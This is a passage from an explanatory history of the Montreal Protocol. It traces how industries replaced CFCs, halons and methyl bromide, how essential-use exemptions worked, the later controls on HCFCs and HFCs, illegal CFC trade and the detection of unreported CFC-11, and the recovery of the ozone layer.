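Accounts differ on how quickly the military changed. Andersen and colleagues praise it for abandoning specifications wholesale and sharing new technology worldwide. Siegel complained in January 1992 that the Pentagon had no timetable for revising the specifications, and that military contractors were moving more slowly than commercial computer and telephone companies. Some officials were rewriting the rules mainly because suppliers expected to run out of CFC cleaning agents. Andersen co-chaired the Pentagon committee that approved alternatives, so he had reason to judge the military favorably. But Siegel was writing midway through the process,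 and the two accounts are compatible if most of the rules changed after 1991. In any case, commercial manufacturers did not need to wait for the third set of results, because dozens had given up ozone-depleting solvents before IPC published it.

### Rivals share their results

Northern Telecom and AT&T competed fiercely to sell telephone equipment, but according to Meadows, they joined the EPA in testing 40 fluxes and 14 hydrocarbon cleaners for effectiveness, toxicity, flammability and environmental harm. The best cleaner depended on the circuit board's metals and flux, and manufacturers sometimes had to redesign the board to suit the cleaner.

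This collaboration led to the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection (ICOLP). *News focus*, a notice in an air-pollution journal, lists its nine founders as AT&T, Boeing, Digital Equipment, Ford, General Electric, Honeywell, Motorola, Northern Telecom and Texas Instruments. IBM, Hitachi, Toshiba and Matsushita joined later, according to the membership list in *Conservation and Recycling Practices for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform*, by Thome, Allen and colleagues. The EPA and the cooperative wrote that handbook and five others for anyone to use, including guides to water-based cleaning and no-clean soldering. Members gave up little by sharing their methods, since customers did not choose a telephone based on how its circuit boards were cleaned.

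It was harder to get small suppliers to change. Siegel noted that many had done nothing, for lack of money or interest. The large companies found a way to press them after American law began to require labels on products made with ozone-depleting substances. A computer could contain thousands of components of unknown origin, so manufacturers feared they would have to label everything. According to Andersen and colleagues, the EPA quietly agreed not to enforce the rule for electronics if companies removed the substances from their supply chains. The companies then told suppliers that they would buy only parts certified as free of ozone-depleting substances, and offered to finance the change and pay more if necessary.

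The same approach worked abroad. In Thailand, ICOLP members found that multinational companies making goods for export used 80 or 90% of the country's ozone-depleting solvents. The companies pledged to stop using these solvents in their overseas factories within a year of stopping at home.

### How quickly companies stopped

AT&T aimed to end its CFC use by the end of 1994 and did so by 1993, according to *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination*. The October 1994 revision of *Eliminating CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform in Precision Cleaning Operations* (Baxter, Karmali and colleagues, 1991) lists about 90 companies that had given up ozone-depleting solvents by then, without giving the date for each. It also records that two countries banned most uses of CFC-113 years before the treaty's deadline.

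| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1989 | IBM's plant in San Jose, California, emits 230,000 pounds of CFC-113, down from nearly 1.5 million in 1987 |
| January 1991 | Sweden ends the use of CFC-113, except for dry cleaning textiles |
| July 1991 | Norway does the same |
| 1993 | AT&T has ended its CFC use |
| October 1994 | Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, Northern Telecom, Seiko Epson, Sony and Toshiba are among those that have given up ozone-depleting solvents |
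| January 1996 | Treaty deadline for developed countries to end CFC production and imports, except for essential uses |

World consumption of CFC-113 fell by 54% between 1988 and 1992, before the treaty required any country to go below its 1986 level. Companies were responding to the cuts they expected, to national laws and taxes, and to public pressure. Environmental groups used a new federal register of emissions to publish the names of the largest polluters, and held a rally at IBM's San Jose plant on Earth Day in 1989. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a manager at a large electronics company on why it had not waited for a drop-in substitute: "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace."

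In July 1989 the treaty's technology panel forecast that users could give up CFC-113 as a solvent by 2000. Cleaning then accounted for about 16% of the world's use of controlled CFCs. UNEP reports that the panel expected users to choose among many alternatives and depend only partly on new HCFCs. The panel was right about the alternatives, but the leading companies finished at least five years sooner than it had thought necessary. Falkner writes that CFC-113 nearly disappeared from the international agenda "against all expectations of policymakers and industrialists." That was true of expectations in 1987, but by mid-1989 the experts already thought a complete phase-out was feasible. They were well placed to know, because Andersen chaired the group that wrote the solvents chapter while also organising the tests.

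DuPont had expected a slower transition in which it would sell the replacement. In February 1988 it introduced Freon SMT, an interim cleaner with 25% less ozone-depletion potential, but that October it was still looking for a long-term product. It told the Hague workshop that once new substitutes were in commercial production, users would need at least three to five more years to change their factories. Even if DuPont had found the right solvent in October 1988 and brought it to market in five years, customers who waited for it would have finished between 1996 and 1998, while AT&T had finished by 1993.

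### Food packaging

Makers of foam food packaging moved even faster, though they did rely on a chemical producer. On 12 April 1988, less than three weeks after DuPont announced its phase-out, 15 American companies said they would stop using CFCs in egg cartons, fast-food boxes and similar products by the end of the year. McDonald's and other chains had warned they would no longer buy packaging made with CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The companies accounted for about 2% of American CFC use, or 3% by the industry's own figure.

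Hydrocarbons could also blow the foam, but many companies found them too expensive to adopt immediately. HCFC-22 was easier to use, and DuPont had introduced an alternative blowing agent for fast-food packaging in January. The EPA helped HCFC-22 get quick approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Environmental groups agreed to end their campaign against the packaging, and manufacturers promised to switch to hydrocarbons as soon as they safely could. The industry's representative expected the new containers to cost only slightly more and to look nearly the same.

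### Who set the pace

Falkner argues that histories of the treaty pay too much attention to governments and chemical producers, and too little to the industries that bought CFCs. The treaty set no separate limits for different uses, so it cannot explain why electronics companies cut their consumption while refrigeration companies were still increasing theirs. He gives three reasons why electronics companies broke away from their chemical suppliers:

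- The solvent was a tiny part of the value of the finished product. Northern Telecom had revenues of $4.9 billion in 1987, so even at $5 a kilogram, its million kilograms of CFC-113 would have cost only about 0.1% of that.
- Electronics companies did not think their business depended on close ties to the chemical industry.
- They were used to changing their technology quickly.

Refrigeration companies, by contrast, worked closely with chemical producers and relied on them for a new refrigerant.

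The users' choices also affected the treaty. In 1990, producers of methyl chloroform, another cleaning solvent, lobbied against adding it to the list of controlled substances. Falkner thinks electronics companies weakened the producers' case by showing that they could clean without such solvents.

His argument is better at explaining why some industries gave up CFCs before others than why they gave them up at all. Electronics companies had shown little interest in giving up CFC-113 before governments agreed to restrict it. They also had an easier technical problem than refrigeration companies. A solvent does not stay in the finished product, so a factory could change its cleaning process without having to supply more CFC-113 for products it had already sold.

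German refrigerators provide better evidence for Falkner, because the technical problem was the same there as elsewhere. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs or HFC-134a. Germany's main manufacturers campaigned against hydrocarbons, then adopted them when the market shifted. By 1996, hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. American manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a and resisted the change, and US safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon models out. The European Community's deadline for ending CFC production was only about a year apart from that of the United States. Yet the German chemical company Hoechst lost most of its home market for a replacement refrigerant in household refrigerators, while American producers kept theirs.

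## Fire extinguishers and inhalers: deadlines that arrived before substitutes

Most companies that made refrigerators, cars and circuit boards had a replacement by the time CFC production ended in developed countries, but users of halon fire extinguishers and makers of asthma inhalers often did not. Governments kept the deadlines anyway. Halon users had to rely mainly on existing stocks, while inhaler makers could apply each year for permission to buy newly made CFCs.

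### Halons without a replacement

Extinguishers aimed by hand commonly used halon-1211, while fixed systems flooded a whole room or engine compartment with halon-1301. Camm and Lachman (1993), in *Energy Effects of Ending the Department of Defense's Use of Chemicals*, explain that the US military used halons to protect valuable equipment close to people. A halon system could discharge in an occupied room without harming anyone, and it left no residue. Water would have ruined a computer, and carbon dioxide can kill at the concentrations needed to put out a fire.

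The treaty's technology panel found in July 1989 that no other chemical had properties equivalent to those of halons. According to UNEP, it warned that once countries had cut halon use by 60 to 80%, they might have to either keep using halons where they were most essential and accept the damage to the ozone layer, or stop and accept a greater risk of fire. The panel was more optimistic about every major use of CFCs.

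Governments nevertheless set a halon deadline of January 1994, two years before the one for CFCs. They could do so because a fire extinguisher uses up its halon only when it discharges or leaks. Much of the halon in fixed systems sat unused in cylinders, and users had released a lot of the rest in tests, training and false alarms. Users could stop emptying systems just to test them, and could recover halon from buildings where it wasn't essential to supply those who still needed it.

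McCarson and Tapscott (1995), in *Impact to USAF from National and International Restrictions*, report a study from 1990 and 1991 which found that halon replacements were developing more slowly than CFC replacements. They recommended that the US Air Force conserve and recycle halon at once and set up a managed bank for critical missions. American tax law also encouraged recycling by exempting recycled halon from the tax on new halon-1301, which was due to rise from 25 cents a pound in 1993 to $26.50 in 1994.

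Many other users switched to different fire protection. The 1989 panel had thought that industry could get equal protection at similar cost from fire-resistant construction, fewer flammable materials near valuable equipment, and backup copies of computer records. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), fire experts told governments that month that data centres now often use HFCs and that some could use inert gases instead. Inert gases put out a fire by diluting the oxygen, which takes a lot of gas, so these systems need more space for cylinders than halon did. Office buildings usually have room for the extra cylinders, but aircraft have little.

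### Aircraft still depend on old halon

More than thirty years after the deadline, airliners still rely on halon-1301 to protect their engines and cargo holds from fire. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which succeeded the 1989 technology and economics panels, has repeatedly estimated how long the remaining halon will last. The table uses figures from TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

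| Year of estimate | Halon-1301 left in the world (tonnes) | Available to refill systems (tonnes) | Likely run-out date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | 31,661 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

About half of the remaining halon is in Japan. The available supply shrinks faster than the total because owners use it to refill systems that discharge or leak. In one of TEAP's scenarios, aircraft hold about 2,500 tonnes and lose 12% of it a year, or 300 tonnes, which owners have to replace.

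Scrapped ships have also supplied much less halon than experts had hoped. An earlier study estimated that they could provide 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but the latest data from India and Bangladesh show only 22 tonnes over three years. TEAP found that shipowners often remove the cylinders first to use as spares, and that thieves steal others. Governments have also complained that some owners destroy halon to earn carbon credits, as recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/4*. (The Ozone Secretariat is the treaty's administrative office.)

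Aircraft designs now in production will need halon for at least another 50 years, decades after the available stock is likely to run out. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, had set a deadline for replacing halon in the cargo holds of new models, which applied if their makers sought certification after 28 November 2024 (aircraft industry paper submitted to ICAO, 2022). In 2025 ICAO's member states asked for a proposal for a revised deadline.

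The leading candidate for cargo holds is a mixture of carbon dioxide and the compound 2-BTP. By mid-2026 the mixture was still awaiting American approval, and no aircraft manufacturer had approved it. Manufacturers are reluctant to commit to 2-BTP because the European Union may restrict it under planned rules on PFAS, a large class of fluorinated chemicals. TEAP expects no other new agent to reach the market for at least ten years.

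Hand-held extinguishers were easier to replace. Pilots in Britain had to remove halon ones from aircraft cabins by the end of 2025, according to AOPA UK, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

ICAO's members have also encouraged governments to consider seeking an essential-use exemption for cargo holds that would let companies make halon-1301 again. Canada and Australia said at the July 2026 talks that they were worried about the run-out date, but governments closed the discussion without a decision and may return to it in 2027.

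### How an essential-use exemption works

The exemption process starts with the companies that want the substance. EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers* describes the American stages for inhalers.

1. More than a year ahead, the EPA invites companies to apply for permission to make or import CFCs for inhalers.
2. The US government nominates the use and an amount. It has to show that the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. It also has to show that users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and that existing stocks and recycled material cannot meet the need.
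3. TEAP's experts review the nomination, and a working group of governments considers their recommendation.
4. A meeting of the treaty's members authorises an amount for a particular year.
5. The EPA divides up to that amount among the companies.

Applicants had to make their case again for later years, so a company that wanted CFCs indefinitely had to keep showing that it had no alternative, even as competitors developed one.

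The requirement to use stocks first helps explain why halon exemptions were small. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists halon exemptions only for 1996 to 2000. The 1998 exemption was entirely for halon-2402 in Russia, according to the Secretariat's *Annex VI*.

| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) | Halons exempted (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 13,870 | 352 |
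| 1998 | 11,989 | 255 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 90 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 0 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 0 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1,928 | 0 |
| 2009 | 682 | 0 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 0 |
| 2012 | 908 | 0 |
| 2015 | 258 | 0 |

### Why inhalers took so long

Nearly all the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers. An inhaler contains a drug dissolved or suspended in liquid propellant, and a valve measures out each dose. HFC-134a, a replacement propellant, did not dissolve all the same ingredients as CFCs and affected the rubber in the valves differently, so companies had to change the formula and often the valve. They then had to show that each puff still delivered the right dose in droplets small enough to reach the lungs.

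The propellant also had to meet a higher safety standard than a refrigerant, because people with damaged lungs would breathe it in several times a day, perhaps for decades. After the gas passed its toxicity tests, companies still needed clinical trials for their new products and approval from regulators in each country, and an inhaler for one drug did little for patients who needed another.

Drug companies are now working to replace inhaler propellants again, this time with ones that warm the climate less. TEAP counts at least ten companies developing such inhalers. The first went on sale in Britain only after several years of major effort, even though its makers had long experience of replacing CFCs.

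The last CFC exemption was for 2015, although the 1989 panel had expected such uses to end by 2010 at the latest. The European Union and the United States received most of the early exemptions, and in 1999 they could use 5,000 and 3,906 tonnes respectively. Exemptions jumped in 2010 because developing countries reached their own CFC deadline that year and had to start applying too. By 2014 only China and Russia had exemptions for inhalers, of 235 and 212 tonnes.

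Governments authorised more CFCs than inhaler makers needed, at least in the early years. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an industry article, reports that CFC use in inhalers peaked at about 10,000 tonnes in 1997, when governments had exempted 13,531 tonnes. Some margin was sensible for a medicine that people need to breathe, but companies were not facing a tight limit.

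The exempted amount then rose by 14% between 2001 and 2004, although companies had started selling inhalers without CFCs. In November 2003, governments adopted a stricter rule for salbutamol, the most common drug for relieving asthma attacks. From December 2005, they would authorise no more CFCs for a developed country that had not submitted a plan to stop using CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol. European countries were also ruling CFCs non-essential for one drug after another as suitable replacements became available.

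The exempted amount fell by 57% between 2004 and 2005. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) lists an American allowance for inhalers of 1,820 tonnes in 2005, and by 2007 the allowance had fallen to 167 tonnes. It is hard to know how much of this the new rule caused, since replacement products were already spreading. But the timing suggests that governments could have pushed harder before 2003, at least for salbutamol.

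### Methyl bromide and the critical-use exemption

Exemptions caused much more trouble with methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers put into soil before planting to kill insects, worms, fungi and weeds. Exporters also use it to fumigate grain and timber. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, and developed countries later agreed to end production by January 2005, except for exempted uses.

The test for these exemptions was easier to pass than the one for inhalers. Under the rule reproduced in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a government could nominate a use as "critical" if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. Nobody had to show that the use protected health or was critical for society, so a strawberry grower could qualify if the alternatives cost too much.

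Governments could not agree on the first methyl bromide exemptions at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they had to call the treaty's first extraordinary meeting the following March (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2004). They compromised on a "double cap," which limited both how much methyl bromide growers could use and how much companies could newly produce. If a country's production limit was lower than its use limit, growers had to get the difference from stocks. Governments also agreed to review how the expert committee on methyl bromide worked. The exemptions they eventually approved for 2005 were larger than those for CFCs in any year, and they needed another extraordinary meeting that July.

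The list of critical uses did get shorter. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* notes that American growers of ginger, tobacco and turf no longer needed exemptions, nor did golf courses or companies storing cocoa beans and pistachios. Governments were still approving exemptions for a few uses in 2024, almost twenty years after the deadline. Only one country had an exemption for 2025, and no country applied in 2026. TEAP estimates that countries have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of these uses over 30 years, including reductions before 2005.

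The treaty also exempts methyl bromide, with no end date, when it is used in quarantine to kill foreign pests in traded goods or for routine fumigation shortly before shipment. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024 and did not have to apply for it each year. TEAP thinks some quarantine uses may need methyl bromide for a long time, but that several alternatives work at least as well for fumigation before shipment. It also reports that atmospheric methyl bromide has stopped falling. The exemption may not be the only reason, since surveys have found unreported uses and some of the gas may come from illegal use on farms or elsewhere.

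### Did exemptions save the schedule or weaken it?

Exemptions probably kept the CFC phase-out on schedule. Governments brought the deadline forward at the same 1992 meeting where they added the exemption. Without it, they would have had to choose between cutting off asthma patients' inhalers, ignoring the treaty and delaying the deadline. Delaying it for the sake of inhalers would have let refrigerator makers and everyone else keep buying new CFCs too.

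The exempted amounts were also small. The exemptions for 1996 equalled less than 2% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that reporting companies made in 1986. All the CFC exemptions from 1996 to 2015 total about 101,000 tonnes, or seven weeks of production at the 1986 rate.

Governments had promised a complete CFC phase-out in London in 1990 without any such exemption, and drug companies might have moved faster, or built up large stocks as halon users did, if they had believed that promise. Generous allowances and the stalled progress after 2001 support this view. But faster work could not have removed the need for clinical trials, and no government was likely to let patients go without inhalers to test a company's resolve. A better criticism is that governments should have ended exemptions sooner for drugs that already had a good replacement.

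Methyl bromide exemptions did more to weaken the schedule. Exemptions for critical uses continued for two decades, partly because governments had agreed to consider market disruption as well as health and safety. But farmers had to keep reapplying, experts checked their claims, and the exempted amount eventually reached zero. The unlimited exemption for quarantine and shipping has lasted longer, even where alternatives exist.

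Halon stocks had a similar drawback. They let governments end production on time without leaving aircraft unprotected, but they also let the aviation industry keep buying halon for decades without applying for an exemption. Engineers faced an unusually hard problem, and aircraft take a long time to certify. Still, the industry would have had more reason to look for a replacement before the stocks ran low if it had been required to justify its supply every year.

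Using old stocks also did harm. The 2026 estimate of the world's halon-1301 supply was about 10,300 tonnes lower than the 2015 estimate. A tonne of halon-1301 destroys about ten times as much ozone as a tonne of the main CFCs. If most of those 10,300 tonnes escaped, they could destroy about as much ozone as all the CFCs that governments exempted between 1996 and 2015.

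## Later problems: substitutes that warm the climate and illegal CFC production

Exempted uses and old halon stocks did limited damage. Governments had more trouble with the replacements, which they later had to restrict too, and with people who kept making or selling CFCs illegally.

### HCFCs become a target too

The 1987 treaty did not mention HCFCs, so companies could hope to sell them indefinitely. But by 1989 the treaty's scientists had found that lowering chlorine levels would require limiting HCFCs too. In London in 1990, governments adopted a non-binding resolution to end HCFC use by 2040, and by 2020 if possible. They adopted binding limits in Copenhagen two years later, when the plants for the newer HCFCs had just opened or were still under construction.

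From 1996, the protocol capped each developed country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption, all weighted by ozone-depletion potential. Governments had agreed on 3.1% in Copenhagen but lowered the figure in 1995. A country that had used 100 kilotonnes of CFCs and no HCFCs in 1989 could therefore use 2.8 weighted kilotonnes of HCFCs, equal to about 51 actual kilotonnes of HCFC-22 or about 25 of HCFC-141b, which has twice the ozone-depletion potential. The cap then fell in steps to zero in 2030. In 2007 governments brought the main cuts forward and required developing countries to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030, ten years earlier than before.

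DuPont argued in 1990 that limits on HCFCs would discourage investment in them. A producer needs years of sales to recover the cost of a plant. If it expects a ban before then, it may not build, and its customers will keep buying CFCs. The argument was self-interested but reasonable, and the long timetable eased most of the concern. Companies built plants even for HCFC-141b, whose production the United States ended in 2003, about a decade after it reached the market. The early warning probably helped, because investors can plan around a known end date more easily than a surprise ban.

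HCFCs still added chlorine to the air for decades. According to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the treaty's scientific panel, they accounted for about an eighth of the chlorine from controlled substances in the lower atmosphere in 2020. Chlorine from HCFCs was still rising, but less than half as fast as the previous assessment had reported. Later measurements showed it peaking around 2021.

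### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs solved the chlorine problem but not the warming problem. Scientists compare greenhouse gases by global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of gas causes over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The treaty now lists these values:

| Gas | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 4,750 |
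| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | 0 | 675 |

Replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HFC-134a cut the warming by 87%. HFCs still became a serious climate problem because people bought many more refrigerators and air conditioners. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate it would double every five to seven years.

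The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, covered HFCs, but a country could meet its target by cutting other gases instead. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit the production and consumption of HFCs specifically. As with CFCs, the limits apply to a weighted total, but each gas is weighted by its global warming potential instead of its ozone-depletion potential.

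| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Governments promised only to reduce HFC use, whereas they had promised to end CFC use. Substitutes for HFCs existed for many uses but not all, and the remaining 15 to 20% allows for the uses where HFCs are hardest to replace. This commitment was more cautious than the one made in London in 1990, when even the main replacements for CFCs were still in toxicity tests.

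By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all of them have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. China introduced production and import quotas in 2024. Legal Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reported the environment ministry's statement that China's HFC production has since been below the treaty's limits by the equivalent of 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This comparison makes China's performance look somewhat better than it was, because a developing country's baseline includes 65% of its HCFC baseline as well as its recent HFC use, so the first limit was easy to stay under.

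Money may be harder to find than legal commitments. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is about half of the panel's lower figure. Still, the unspent money suggests that the fund has not always been short of cash.

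Chemical companies have developed another generation of refrigerants, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). These resemble HFCs but have a double bond between two carbon atoms, so they break down within days or weeks and cause little direct warming. At one site in central Europe, the background levels of two HFOs rose tenfold between 2016 and 2020. Some HFOs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. The 2022 assessment found that its concentrations were generally well below known toxic levels, but recommended further study because the acid will accumulate.

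### Would waiting have produced better substitutes?

One could argue that governments forced companies to choose substitutes too soon. With another decade, chemists might have found something harmless and skipped HCFCs and HFCs.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the air conditioners in a fleet of cars leak one tonne of refrigerant a year. If they leak HFC-134a from 1995 to 2030, they cause as much warming as about 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If they leak CFC-12 instead, they cause the same warming in 4.6 years. Continuing to use CFC-12 while waiting for a better substitute than HFC-134a would therefore have helped the climate only if a nearly harmless refrigerant had been ready by about 2000. Carmakers started using one, HFO-1234yf, in about 2012. By then the CFC-12 would have caused more than three times as much warming as all 35 years of HFC-134a, and it would also have destroyed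 ozone.

There is also little reason to think that chemists would have used the extra time to look for HFOs. DuPont and Honeywell developed HFO-1234yf for cars after a 2006 European law banned refrigerants with a warming potential above 150 from new models. The CFC rules had not rewarded a low warming potential, although producers already knew about the problem. A DuPont vice-president had mentioned it in his 1987 article on the company's research. To get substitutes with a low warming potential, governments needed to ask for them, and they could have done so without delaying the CFC deadline.

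A fast change can even favour better substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that when American customers turned against CFC sprays in the 1970s, the market moved too quickly for DuPont to commercialise a less harmful alternative. Manufacturers switched to pumps and hydrocarbons, which contain no chlorine and cause little warming. A slower change might have given them time to adopt another fluorinated gas.

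The argument for waiting is stronger for household refrigerators, since a few more years might have led some American manufacturers to choose hydrocarbons instead of HFC-134a. But German manufacturers had also planned to use HFC-134a and switched to hydrocarbons within a few years, so the CFC deadline cannot have been the main obstacle to using them.

Ending CFC use has also done a great deal for the climate. The 2022 assessment puts the warming avoided by mid-century at about 0.5 to 1°C, compared with a scenario the panel calls extreme, in which emissions of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 to 3.5% a year. CFC production was growing about twice that fast in the mid-1980s, but 3% annual growth from 1987 to 2050 would have multiplied emissions more than sixfold, and some markets would surely have become saturated before then. The true benefit is therefore probably near the lower end of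 the range or below it.

The same assessment estimates that without controls, HFCs would warm the surface by 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. If countries comply with the Kigali Amendment, the figure falls to about 0.04°C. Both estimates exclude HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Even if governments had never controlled HFCs, the phase-out would probably have been better for the climate than continued growth in CFCs.

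### Smuggled refrigerant in the 1990s

The deadline for developed countries created a black market because CFCs were still cheap elsewhere. Developing countries could legally make them until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline and kept producing until 2000. In the United States, owners of older cars needed CFC-12 to refill their air conditioners. The federal tax on CFC-12 reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, several times what the chemical itself had cost before the treaty.

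Smugglers mainly either labelled new CFC-12 as recycled, which companies could still trade, or declared that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then sold it there. Inspectors could test whether a cylinder contained CFC-12 but not whether the gas was new, because properly recycled gas meets the same purity standard. Customs officials in Miami ranked smuggled CFCs second only to illegal drugs by value.

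Estimates of the illegal CFC trade in the mid-1990s ran as high as 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide. These estimates are uncertain, but 20,000 tonnes would have been more than all the CFCs that governments exempted in 1996, though less than 3% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that reporting companies made in 1986. The black market undercut companies that sold legal recycled gas and gave car owners a reason to put off converting their air conditioners.

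In 1997 governments amended the treaty to require licences for imports and exports, so that officials in one country could check a shipment against records in another. Donors also paid Russia to close its CFC plants by the end of 2000. The American market then shrank as owners scrapped old cars. In November 2026 governments were still discussing better licensing and action against illegal trade, but could not agree even on voluntary measures, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

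### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

A larger violation came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reported in *Nature* that somebody was apparently making CFC-11 again. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty had required all of them to stop by 2010.

The scientists could estimate emissions without visiting a factory. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly steady rate, so the gas has an average lifetime of about 52 years. The amount in the air changes by whatever people emit minus whatever sunlight destroys, which means that:

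emissions = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,200 kilotonnes of CFC-11, so sunlight destroys about 100 a year. If the total falls by 45 kilotonnes a year, emissions must be 55. If it falls by only 30, emissions must have risen to 70. Old insulating foam slowly releases the CFC-11 inside it, so some emissions were normal, but these should have declined gradually.

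Instead, CFC-11 concentrations fell about half as fast after 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. They found that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, as it would if the new emissions came from the north. Old foam was an unlikely source, because owners would have had to start scrapping it much faster. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

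To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there rose sharply when the wind came from certain directions, and the team used computer models of the wind to work out which areas the gas had come from. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which China was also phasing out.

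That detail complicates the case for restricting substitutes quickly. When governments make a transitional chemical scarce, some users will switch to something better, but others may go back to the old one if they can get it. Enforcement also failed, since somebody was making CFC-11 on a large scale to supply the factories.

After the findings became public, China stepped up inspections, and emissions fell quickly. Global CFC-11 emissions were down to about 45,000 (±10,000) tonnes in both 2019 and 2020. According to the 2022 assessment, the decline in eastern China explains about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global drop. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, also fell there, from 11,300 tonnes in 2016 to 6,300 in 2019. So did emissions of CFC-12, which factories can make alongside CFC-11. These declines are good evidence that factories had stopped making CFC-11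 and were not just storing it.

Six years of extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year would total 78,000 tonnes, about three-quarters of all the CFCs that governments exempted between 1996 and 2015. Foam makers sealed some of the illegal gas into insulation, from which it will leak for decades. The panel estimates that the unreported production will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years and of global ozone by about one year.

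The monitoring system detected the violation, but detection took more than five years and depended on where the stations happened to be. Scientists never located the source of a large part of the extra emissions because many regions have no station nearby. At the November 2026 meeting, governments discussed new stations in the regions with the fewest but could not agree on how to run them.

### The ozone layer now

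The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993 at 3.66 parts per billion and had fallen by 11.5% by 2020. Under the original Montreal limits, the scientists of 1989 had expected about 8 parts per billion by 2050. The 2022 assessment is the latest that the panel has published in full, and NOAA lists the 2026 edition for release at the end of the year. It expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around these dates:

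| Region | Expected return to 1980 level |
| --- | --- |
| World average, excluding the polar regions | 2040 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Antarctic | 2066 |

The evidence of recovery is clearest in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica in September. Over most of the world, total ozone is still about 2% below its average for 1964 to 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions has not begun to recover. Models predict a small increase there at middle latitudes, and scientists do not yet know why measurements do not show one.

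The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at its seasonal peak. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the Antarctic air cold enough for the clouds on which chlorine destroys ozone. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Since 2000, these substances have fallen by about a third over Antarctica, relative to their levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

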